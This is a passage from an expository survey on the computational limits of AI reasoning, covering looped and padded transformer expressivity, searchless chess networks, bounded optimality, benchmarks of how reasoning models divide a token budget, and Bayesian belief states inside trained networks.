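A model can also take more sequential steps without writing text. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, which increases its depth without adding weights. This is one form of latent reasoning, in which a model carries out intermediate steps in its internal activations instead of in words. Padding the input with blank tokens lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds no sequential steps.

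Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰ and no others. If it also loops about log n times, where n is the input length, it can solve the problems in TC¹, which contains TC⁰. If it can loop any fixed power of log n times, it can solve the problems in NC, the class that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold for several types of attention and different model widths.

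| Computation before the answer | Problems within reach | Five-door tiger | Every MDP | Every finite-horizon POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | At most TC⁰ | No | No | No |
| One pass with padding | TC⁰ | No | No | No |
| Padding and about log n loops | TC¹ | Yes | No | No |
| Padding and (log n)ᵈ loops, for any fixed d | NC | Yes | No | No |
| Chain of thought of polynomial length | P | Yes | Yes | No |

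The first four "no" entries in the last column follow from a proof that PSPACE-complete problems need more memory than any problem in NC. Every other "no" relies on an unproved but widely held conjecture. Short loops probably can't solve MDPs in general, because P-complete problems seem to need many sequential steps, however many processors are available. The difficulty comes from chance, since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that parallel algorithms solve MDPs quickly when each action has only one possible outcome. A looped transformer with padding could therefore plan a route through a known maze in relatively few loops, if training found the right weights.

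With enough loops, latent reasoning can match chain of thought. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) summarizes proofs that looped transformers can do any polynomial-time computation, and that they are more powerful than chain of thought when both get only about log n iterations. One loop updates every token's numbers at once, while one step of chain of thought adds a single token. Another of the proofs shows that m loops can reproduce m steps of chain of thought. But *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof's construction also adds m token positions and widens the network, so the loops alone do not account for the result.

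Changing the type of layer can also raise the limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that models combining attention with recurrent layers, which pass information from token to token, can solve every problem in NC¹ at a fixed depth if they have enough padding. Such a model could solve the five-door problem in one pass.

The practical gains are less clear. Le and colleagues describe an experiment that compared a looped model, which applied a 12-layer block twice, with an ordinary 24-layer transformer. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text. Both models ran 24 layers in sequence, so the difference came from sharing weights rather than from extra steps. According to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), looped architectures have only begun to scale up to general language modelling. The amount of text a looped model writes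 is no longer a good measure of how many steps it took.

### Amortization

Amortization means doing a large computation during training so that a learned function that needs little compute can replace it at decision time. The counter that plays the repeated tiger game is a small example.

Complexity theorists call a similar arrangement advice. An algorithm with advice receives an extra string that may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself, and that may be arbitrarily hard to compute. A network's weights resemble advice in that training fixes them before the question arrives. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper defines "advice transformers" and shows that, with suitable advice of polynomial length, they can solve problems that no constant-depth circuit family can solve if its circuits must be generated by a simple program. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve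 Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T steps of chain of thought can imitate any circuit with T gates, if the weights can vary with input length. Such a transformer could solve any problem that is solvable in polynomial time with advice.

A trained network's weights are a weaker resource than advice, because training has to find them from a limited number of examples. Even ideal advice probably can't make every problem easy. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if advice of polynomial length made SAT solvable in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct, would collapse. So a network of reasonable size probably can't quickly solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, however much computation goes into preparing its weights, though it may quickly solve most of the instances that come up.

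### Searchless chess

Chess is a good test of how far amortization can go, because strong play normally depends on search and there are far too many positions to memorize. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million online games for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To choose a move, their system runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and plays the one with the highest prediction.

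The largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. Elo measures playing strength, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. In a tournament between programs, however, the network was rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, 2711, so the network should score only eight or nine points in 100 games against Stockfish. Stockfish's rating rose to 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds per position to use freely. Chess masters who studied the network's games found that in most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game.

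Search also contributed slightly to the ratings. Stockfish's evaluations gave every forced win a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten. The network therefore switched between plans in winning positions and sometimes failed to finish the game. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated each of its top five moves above 99%. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, caution against calling such networks grandmasters, because the label is based on ratings from online blitz or from games between engines, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

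In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer around the geometry of the chessboard and trained it to imitate Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a neural network with search. The transformer reached a rating of 2374 with one forward pass per position, using about 2% of the computation that the network of Ruoss and colleagues needs for each move.

| System | One pass per position | One pass per legal move | With search |
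|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, as tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | 2711 (its teacher) |
| Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | – |

The Chessformer ratings come from a separate tournament, on a scale anchored to the earlier network's rating of 2,299. For AlphaZero and Leela, 400 simulated lines of play per move added more than 400 points to the best result without search. More search can add many more points to a weaker network. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

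In systems like Leela, amortization and search also improve each other. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, the network suggests which moves the search should explore, and training then adjusts the network to predict how often the search tried each move. The next search starts from better suggestions. (Whether such a network also looks ahead within a forward pass is a separate question, which its internal activations can help to answer.)

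### Where amortization breaks

A single forward pass becomes less reliable as the required calculation gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate and counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
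| 5 | 58.0% |

Only a little of the decline occurs because longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong. If the network found each of five moves as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would solve 99.7% of the longest problems. Comparing neighbouring rows suggests that it finds the first move of a five-move mate only about three-quarters of the time. The network also does worse on difficult positions. It solved 94% of a large sample of chess puzzles but only 60% of those in the hardest group.

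Some of the loss comes from imitating a player that searches. A risky move that is best for a program that can calculate the consequences may be a mistake for one that can't. A network playing alone also reaches positions that rarely occur in its teacher's games. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the network further on games it played against itself without search. Its success rate on four-move mates rose from 77% to 81%, but its playing strength hardly changed. Training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle score even more but lowered its playing strength by about 260 Elo points, so training that improves a network's answers on some positions can worsen them on others.

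Unfamiliar positions cause larger losses in playing strength. Chess960 has the same rules as chess but shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The smallest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network and found that unfamiliar positions hurt the quality of its moves more than their legality. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's top move. It outplayed two of Stockfish's weaker settings in ordinary chess but ranked below both in Chess960. Against online opponents, many of them human, its rating was about the same in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, rely on memorized openings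 and patterns, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

More varied training data can help with unfamiliar positions, but not if the answers have no pattern to learn. A question about 32 yes-or-no features has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. If the correct answers are random, storing one bit for each input would fill about 270 million 16-bit weights, and each additional feature doubles that number. Answers that follow from a short rule can also be too hard to learn, such as the outputs of cryptographic functions.

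## How thinking time is rationed

A chess network without search uses the same amount of computation on an obvious recapture as on a five-move checkmate. A language model that writes a chain of thought can write ten words for one question and ten thousand for the next, so something has to determine when it stops. Deciding how long to think is part of deciding well for every agent except an ideal one, which can think without using time or computation. Several studies from 2026 test how well reasoning models (language models trained to write long chains of thought before they answer) make this decision.

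### From satisficing to bounded optimality

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they consider options one at a time and take the first that reaches a preset aspiration level. For example, a house seller might accept the first offer above a chosen price. Satisficing describes many real decisions, but it gives no general standard for how well a limited agent ought to do.

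In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent has "type II" rationality if it maximizes expected utility, taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. For example, a chess program with a minute per move should examine the lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find in that minute.

Working out which lines are worth examining also takes computation, often more than choosing the move does. The agent could reason about how to reason, and then about how to do that, without end. Ortega and colleagues describe the difficulty algebraically. If U is the utility of a policy and C is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate it, then maximizing U − C exactly is another problem of perfect rationality. Its utility function is U − C, and it leaves out any penalty for the computation needed to maximize that.

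In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoided the regress by optimizing over programs. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs that can run on it, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L

where V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in real time. If the program thinks for too long and misses a deadline, V already includes the loss.

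A standard that judges an agent by its actions can be impossible to meet, because the best action may be one that no program on the machine could find in time. A standard that judges each deliberation has the same defect. The ideal deliberation about a chess position examines the winning line first, and a program can do that reliably only if it already contains information about where to look. A designer can, however, choose which program the machine runs. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected score. Finding that program is the job of the designer or, in a trained system, the training process, so the agent does not have to do it while playing.

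The best program depends on the environment. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures that differ in speed and quality. The table shows the expected value of running each procedure alone, if an agent with no answer by the deadline gets nothing.

| Procedure | Quality of its answer | Running time | Deadline at 8 seconds | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at a random time within 10 seconds |
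|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 2 s | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 s | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but it finishes before a random deadline only three times in ten. A system trained for one kind of deadline can therefore ration its time badly under another.

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) also let the agent choose a program, and reduce its utility according to the program's complexity, such as its running time. In one example, an agent is asked whether a number is prime. It wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. An ideal agent would never pass, because the answer follows from arithmetic. A limited agent may do best to run a quick test and pass if the test does not finish.

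Apparent biases can be rational when each piece of evidence takes effort to absorb. The agent stops once the next piece is worth less than the effort, and ignores the rest. Two agents with slightly different initial beliefs can then receive the same evidence in the same order, stop at different points, and reach opposite conclusions.

### The value of computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to price a single step of thought in 1991. For an agent with belief state b that is considering a computation c, the value of computation is

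VOC(c, b) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | b′) ] − maxₐ EU(a | b) − cost(c)

Here b′ is the belief state after the computation, and the expectation E averages over the computation's possible results. A computation has positive value only if it might change what the agent does. The agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts once no computation has positive value.

The tiger problem shows how this rule can fail if the agent applies it one step at a time. Each listen can stand for a step of thought that costs 1. At a belief of 0.85, the best act is worth −6.5. Since a second sound cannot improve the choice of door, the formula gives

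VOC = −6.5 − (−6.5) − 1 = −1

The agent therefore stops and accepts −6.5. But from the same point, listening until one side leads by two sounds is worth about +5.0, and listening until one side leads by three is worth about +6.2. The agent misses this because it values the next listen as if no other could follow, although its estimate of what that one listen would add is exact.

In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues model thinking as a Markov decision process in which each action is either another computation or a decision to stop. They prove that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Its decision to stop is reliable if it would also stop in every state that further computation could reach. This condition fails at a belief of 0.85, because a contrary sound would bring the belief back to 0.5, where the rule recommends listening.

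Hay and colleagues also show that an optimal agent's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. At the start of the tiger problem, knowing where the tiger is would raise the agent's expected reward from −45 to 10, so the limit is 55 listens. Listening until one side leads by three takes about 4.2 listens on average. A single run has no such limit because contrary sounds can keep cancelling each other out, so an optimal agent will occasionally incur a total penalty greater than the decision is worth.

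People have used the one-step rule despite its known faults. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that designers of expert systems assumed only one more test would follow because the exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of tests. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) describes the resulting plateaus, where no single observation improves a plan although two together would.

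An agent might try to get past a plateau by valuing information for its own sake. In the tiger problem, the second sound reduces the agent's uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.40 bits on average, even though it cannot improve the immediate decision. Rewarding that reduction would keep the agent listening, but it would also reward learning things that could never affect the agent's choice. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) shows that information gain and the one-step value of a computation match if the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, but not for decisions in general.

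Computation can also be valuable when it gives no new information about the outcome. Halpern and colleagues imagine a secret number in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits reduces the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. The standard theory still assigns no value to learning these digits, because it does not change anyone's beliefs about the secret.

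### Choice with an information cost

Ortega and colleagues avoid pricing individual steps. Their agent starts with a default distribution p₀, the probabilities with which it would act if it did not deliberate, and pays for moving away from it. It chooses a new distribution p to maximize

E[U] − (1/β) · KL(p‖p₀), where KL(p‖p₀) = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The parameter β sets the exchange rate between utility and this cost. The best distribution is

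p*(a) = p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(a) · exp(βU(a)) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, one can solve this equation for U(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only if p equals p*.

Suppose three actions have utilities 10, 8 and 0 and default probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

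| β | Probability of the best action | Probability of the second-best | Probability of the worst | Expected utility | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.001 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 | nearly 0 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

At β = 0.5, the agent almost never takes the worst action, but its defaults favour the second-best action so strongly that it still takes that action more often than the best one.

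The last column relates the formula to search effort. The agent can draw an action at random from its defaults, accept it with probability exp(β(U − 10)), and draw again after a rejection. Ortega and colleagues prove that this procedure produces exactly the distribution p*. A higher β makes the agent pickier, so it inspects more candidates. For a given β, the number of candidates depends only on how common good options are among the defaults, not on how many options exist. This is a form of satisficing in which the agent accepts options probabilistically instead of using a fixed threshold.

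Ortega and colleagues describe an agent that tries to maximize its utility, U, and runs out of resources at an unpredictable moment. To an observer, the agent seems to trade off utility against cost deliberately, so the formula describes its behaviour as if it were doing so. The agent need not calculate the cost of its own thinking, which avoids the regress of thinking about how long to think.

The same formula appears in the training of language models. Developers often fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and a whole response y, the training objective is to maximize

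E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the reward, π is the distribution of the new model's responses to x, and π₀ is that of the starting model. This is the objective above, with responses as actions, reward as utility, the starting model as the default, and λ = 1/β. The optimum is therefore

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

(Papers on language models often write λ as β, which is the inverse of what β means here.) If the three actions in the table were the only responses, a penalty weight of 2 would lead to the best one 44% of the time. Even perfect training under this objective produces a compromise between reward and the starting model's behavior, and real training only approaches that optimum.

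This penalty, however, applies to text that the starting model would have been unlikely to write, whatever its length. A terse answer may be penalized heavily while a rambling one in the starting model's usual style goes unpenalized. The penalty alone therefore gives the model no reason to think less about easy questions.

### Changing strategy within one problem

Behaviour is resource-rational if it strikes the best balance between the quality of its results and the limited computation it uses. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) reviews models of this kind for how people choose strategies, plan, and decide when to stop searching their memories. Reasoning models might acquire similar habits even if their training never penalises them for using computation.

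Hu, Roshan and Varma tested this with 3,000 logic puzzles in *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026). Each puzzle lists 3 to 16 on-off variables, the results of several trials, and a rule such as AND. The model has to find the two variables that determine every result by that rule. It can check one pair of variables at a time against the trials, which requires little memory, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs that don't fit, which requires keeping track of every remaining pair. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with 16.

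Hu and colleagues gave the puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Qwen3, and to two related models without the same reasoning training. Another language model classified the strategy in each response. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. They shifted less when the rule was XOR, which is true if exactly one of the two variables is on, and the Qwen models hardly used elimination for XOR puzzles. The reasoning models stayed almost perfectly accurate under every rule, while the others got worse at XOR as the puzzles grew.

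Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. The change of strategy is real, but the evidence that it is rational is weaker. Their best statistical model, based on the numbers of pairs and trials, has a pseudo-R² of 0.16, so it leaves most of the variation in strategy unexplained. The automatic classifier was also only 86% accurate on a sample of 100 human-labelled responses.

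There is also a gap in their argument that elimination helps less with XOR because each trial rules out fewer possibilities. With 16 variables, half of them on in a given trial, an AND trial leaves on average about 77 of the 120 possible pairs and an XOR trial about 60, so XOR trials rule out more. XOR may instead be difficult because the eliminations are harder to keep track of. When an AND trial comes out true, the model can rule out every variable that was off, whereas an XOR trial rules out particular pairs but never a whole variable.

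Showing that the switch is rational would require comparing how much reasoning the two strategies take on the same puzzles. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the models are copying the way people solve small and large puzzles. Hu and colleagues also raise the possibility that long reasoning compensates for the limits of attention rather than reflecting a deliberate allocation of effort.

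### Sharing one budget among several problems

Rationing is easier to test when several problems share one token budget. Using a token on one problem then means giving up the points it could have added on another. If the next thousand tokens would add 1.0 expected points on one problem and 1.6 on another, they should go to the second, even if the first is worth more points overall.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives models contests of six problems each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, which share a budget of 20% or 80% of what the same model uses without a limit. The model works either without tools under a limit on tokens, or as an agent under a limit on tool actions, with a running count of how many remain. Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each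 of several budget levels, and used the results to find the division of the total budget that would have solved the most problems.

This best division did better than the model in 71 of the 72 combinations of six models, two settings, two budgets and three subjects, and tied in the other. The gap varied widely.

| Model | Subject and setting | Budget | Problems solved, of six | Best division in hindsight |
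|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Mathematics, no tools | 20% | 2.34 | 3.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Abstract reasoning, no tools | 20% | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | Abstract reasoning, tools | 80% | 4.72 | 5.24 |
| Hy-3 | Abstract reasoning, tools | 80% | 0.80 | 4.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mathematics, tools | 20% | 4.46 | 4.46 |

Part of this gap is unavoidable. The comparison relies on knowing which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes, which the model can find out only by trying. Choosing the best of many noisy results also makes the comparison look better than any real strategy would be. Wang and colleagues therefore also considered an equal split, which gives each problem a sixth of the budget. With the looser budget and no tools, the equal split beat the models' own allocation for three of the six models according to the paper's summary and for four according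 to its detailed results. But this comparison also favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded attempt succeeded within the problem's share.

Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first under both budgets, although the order was random. Under the tight budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, where an equal share would be 17%. Wang and colleagues also examined why agents failed on problems that would have received part of the budget under the best division. Under the tight budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was having used the budget on other problems. Under the looser one, the most common cause for four models was giving up after partial progress. Prompt length explains little of this. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy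 fell by about one percentage point on average.

Models with similar general ability also differed widely in how well they divided a budget. Giving them a simple rule for dividing it sometimes helped. Wang and colleagues required three of the models, working with tools under the tight budget, to try every problem briefly before returning to any. In programming, DeepSeek-V4-Pro then solved 4.10 problems instead of 2.60, and the other two models also improved. In abstract reasoning, the same rule reduced Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. A brief attempt at a programming problem produces test results that indicate whether more work will help, while a brief attempt at an abstract puzzle may reveal very little.

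*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with visible point values. The questions in each exam share one token budget, and the model may answer them in any order or skip some. The correlations in the table are averages over all seven models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
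|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Score compared with an equal split, in points | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The near-zero correlation with point value means little for the shortest exams, since a model that can attempt every question has less reason to favour valuable ones. In the longest exams, it shows a clear failure to prioritise. The open models did substantial work on only 40% of the 20 questions, and a question's position predicted their effort far better than its point value did. All seven models scored higher when they solved each question separately with an equal share of the tokens, though this also removed any confusion from handling 20 questions at once.

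Fan and colleagues then ranked the questions by points per token, using the number of tokens each model needed to solve a question on its own. In ten-question exams, the questions that models worked on overlapped 59% with the top of this ranking, the same as chance, and 76% with the earliest questions. Models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had failed even when given 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

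Asking the models to plan their budget made them spread their effort over more questions, but didn't direct it to better ones. In the longest exams, it raised the share of questions that the open models worked on from 40% to 54% but weakened the link between effort and points. The order of the questions mattered more. When the easy questions carried the most points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models did well if those questions came first. If the hard questions came first, the models still worked mostly in the order given and lost 16 to 19 percentage points.

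These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, because a model may adjust its method to the current puzzle without considering whether the tokens would be more useful on another. Fan and colleagues call the response to difficulty reactive, because a model that has started a hard question keeps going as long as it can. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, this might even be a good program for its training environment. If training mostly presented one problem at a time with an ample budget, a model gained nothing by abandoning a problem to save tokens for the next.

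### Training models to be thrifty

Training can also reward economy directly. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for a chain of thought z:

R(z) = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z)

Here x is the question, y is the correct answer and π is the probability the model assigns. The first two terms measure how much the chain of thought raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. The model writes four chains of thought for each training question and is then trained further to imitate those that score above that question's average.

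They compared this method with an established one, STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, whatever its length.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | With a price on tokens | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
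| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | With a price on tokens | 63.5% | 146 |

The models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens, savings that exceed the margin of error, while their gains in accuracy were within it. They saved more on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning, and the smaller model's reasoning was up to half as long on these as on the others.

The reward still differs from the value of computation, because a chain of thought that raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90% earns a reward even though the model would have given that answer anyway. The reward is also calculated separately for each question, with the same γ whether tokens are plentiful or scarce, so it does not train a model to divide a shared budget.

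*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to a question and takes a majority vote. For each training question, the system finds the number of answers that maximizes accuracy minus a penalty per answer. It raises the penalty if total compute exceeds the budget and lowers it if some of the budget is left over. A small classifier then learns to predict the right number of answers from simple features of the question, such as its length, and a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.

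With a target of two answers per question, this raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics from 49.1% to 54.1%, using slightly less computation than always generating two. The largest gain that Zhai and colleagues report, 12.8% in relative terms, came at a target of three answers, but that comparison is less even because their system used 2.58 answers on average and the fixed baseline used only two. The classifier that does the rationing is separate from the language model, which does not itself learn when to stop.

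Oh and Gobet propose adding a stage in which a model would assess a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before reasoning. They cite a finding that models lose almost 20% of their accuracy when they begin with a poor approach, and that later checking rarely makes up the loss. They have not tested their proposal.

### Whether the standard can be met, and whether anything could fail it

Bounded optimality may seem no more useful than the ideal it replaces if the best bounded program is too hard to find. The number of programs that fit in eight megabytes has about 20 million digits, and no training method searches more than a tiny fraction of them. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for all but very simple agents.

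They therefore offer a weaker standard. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, once the environment is complex enough, it does at least as well as any other program would on a machine slower by some constant factor. This standard can be much easier to meet. For a task with an unknown deadline, for instance, an agent can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. This wastes some work, but a machine four times as fast makes up for it.

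Even the strict standard can be applied without knowing the best program, because finding a single better one shows that a system falls short. For example, the rule of trying every problem first was available in advance and used the same budget of tool actions, yet it solved 1.5 more problems per contest than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did by dividing the budget its own way. The model's allocation was therefore not the best possible. The standard gives no reason to assume that training has found an optimum, and a system that did reach one might still look irrational. A limited agent can do better by its own goal if it violates the axioms of expected utility, as Camara's greedy heuristic illustrates.

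The other danger is that the standard becomes too easy to meet. If a critic may choose the costs after seeing the behaviour, every mistake can pass for a sensible saving of effort. In the information-cost model, for example, any distribution p that gives every action some probability is optimal for the utility function

U(a) = (1/β) · log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

The theory can be proved wrong only if the utilities and defaults are known independently. Suppose they are the ones in the earlier table, and an agent chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The ratio of the first two probabilities implies a β of about 0.60, but the ratio of the first and third implies about 0.08. No single exchange rate β fits all three probabilities, so the agent is not making this trade-off.

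The studies of reasoning models differ in whether they set the limits on thinking beforehand or infer them from the models' behavior. Hu and colleagues infer how demanding elimination is from the fact that models avoid it under XOR, so nearly any pattern of strategies could have counted as rational. Wang, Fan and their colleagues announce the budget in advance, and Fan and colleagues also state the points. In the ten-question exams, the models spent about a third of their tokens on questions that they had failed even in isolation, so they had ample room for a quick comparison of the questions, even though comparing them would also use tokens.

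## How trained networks update beliefs

An agent with wrong beliefs will choose badly, however well it rations its thinking. Most of a language model's training scores only its predictions of the next token, and this favours Bayesian updating even though nobody builds a belief state into the model. Researchers have found internal quantities in small networks that closely follow an ideal agent's belief states, but the match is looser in large language models.

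### Why prediction training favours Bayes' rule

Suppose a network trains on transcripts of the tiger problem in which the agent only listens. The tiger stays behind one door throughout a transcript, and each sound comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. The network receives only the words "left" and "right" and must assign a probability to each possible next word. The usual training penalty, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next.

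After one sound from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, so the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. A network that predicts 0.85 instead has an extra loss of 0.053 bits on average. After two sounds from the left, the best prediction for another is 0.829. No transcript mentions a tiger, but the network can get these numbers right only if it somehow accounts for how likely the tiger is to be on each side.

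The same holds for any family of sources. If θ is a source and h is the text so far, the next token is z with probability

P(z | h) = Σ_θ P(θ | h) · P(z | θ, h)

The predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture, which weights each source's prediction by that source's posterior probability. The average log loss of any other predictor q exceeds the mixture's by the KL divergence of q from the mixture, which is never negative. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) adds up these differences over a whole sequence to measure how far a predictor falls short of the Bayesian one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding argument for squared error.

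This helps to explain in-context learning, in which a language model improves at a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. According to *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), any network that trains well on a mixture of sources must learn this way, because the text so far contains evidence about which source produced it.

The argument applies only to the predictor with the lowest possible average loss over the training sources. Training may not reach that optimum, and the loss does not constrain predictions for texts the sources would never produce. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that analysing an ideal learner does not by itself predict how a network will handle sequences held out of training. A low loss also does not show how the network computes its predictions.

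In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, on many related prediction and gambling tasks. The networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. Their internal states also corresponded to those of the optimal agents well enough for each system to approximately simulate the other.

### Belief states in a triangle

Updating is harder if the tiger moves, because old sounds gradually become less relevant. A hidden Markov model describes this situation. It is like a POMDP without actions or rewards, with hidden states that change at random and produce visible tokens.

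In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a family of hidden Markov models with three hidden states and three tokens. Each model works like a tiger problem with three doors. At each step, the tiger moves to each of the other two doors with probability x and otherwise stays put. A sound then comes from the tiger's door with probability α and from each of the others with probability (1 − α)/2. In one of their main experiments, x was 0.15 and α was 0.6.

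If b is the belief state, written as a row of three probabilities, and z is the latest token, the exact update is

b′ = b · M(z) / sum(b · M(z))

For each pair of doors, the matrix M(z) contains the probability that the tiger moves from the first to the second and that z is then observed. With no information, each door has probability 1/3. A sound from door 1 raises that door's probability to 0.6. The tiger's next move lowers it to 0.48, and a second sound from door 1 raises it to 0.735.

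Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one door. (For any number of states, the shape is called a simplex.) Plotting the belief state after every possible sequence of sounds produces a fractal. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports this fractal inside a transformer trained only to predict tokens. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. A linear map from those numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal.

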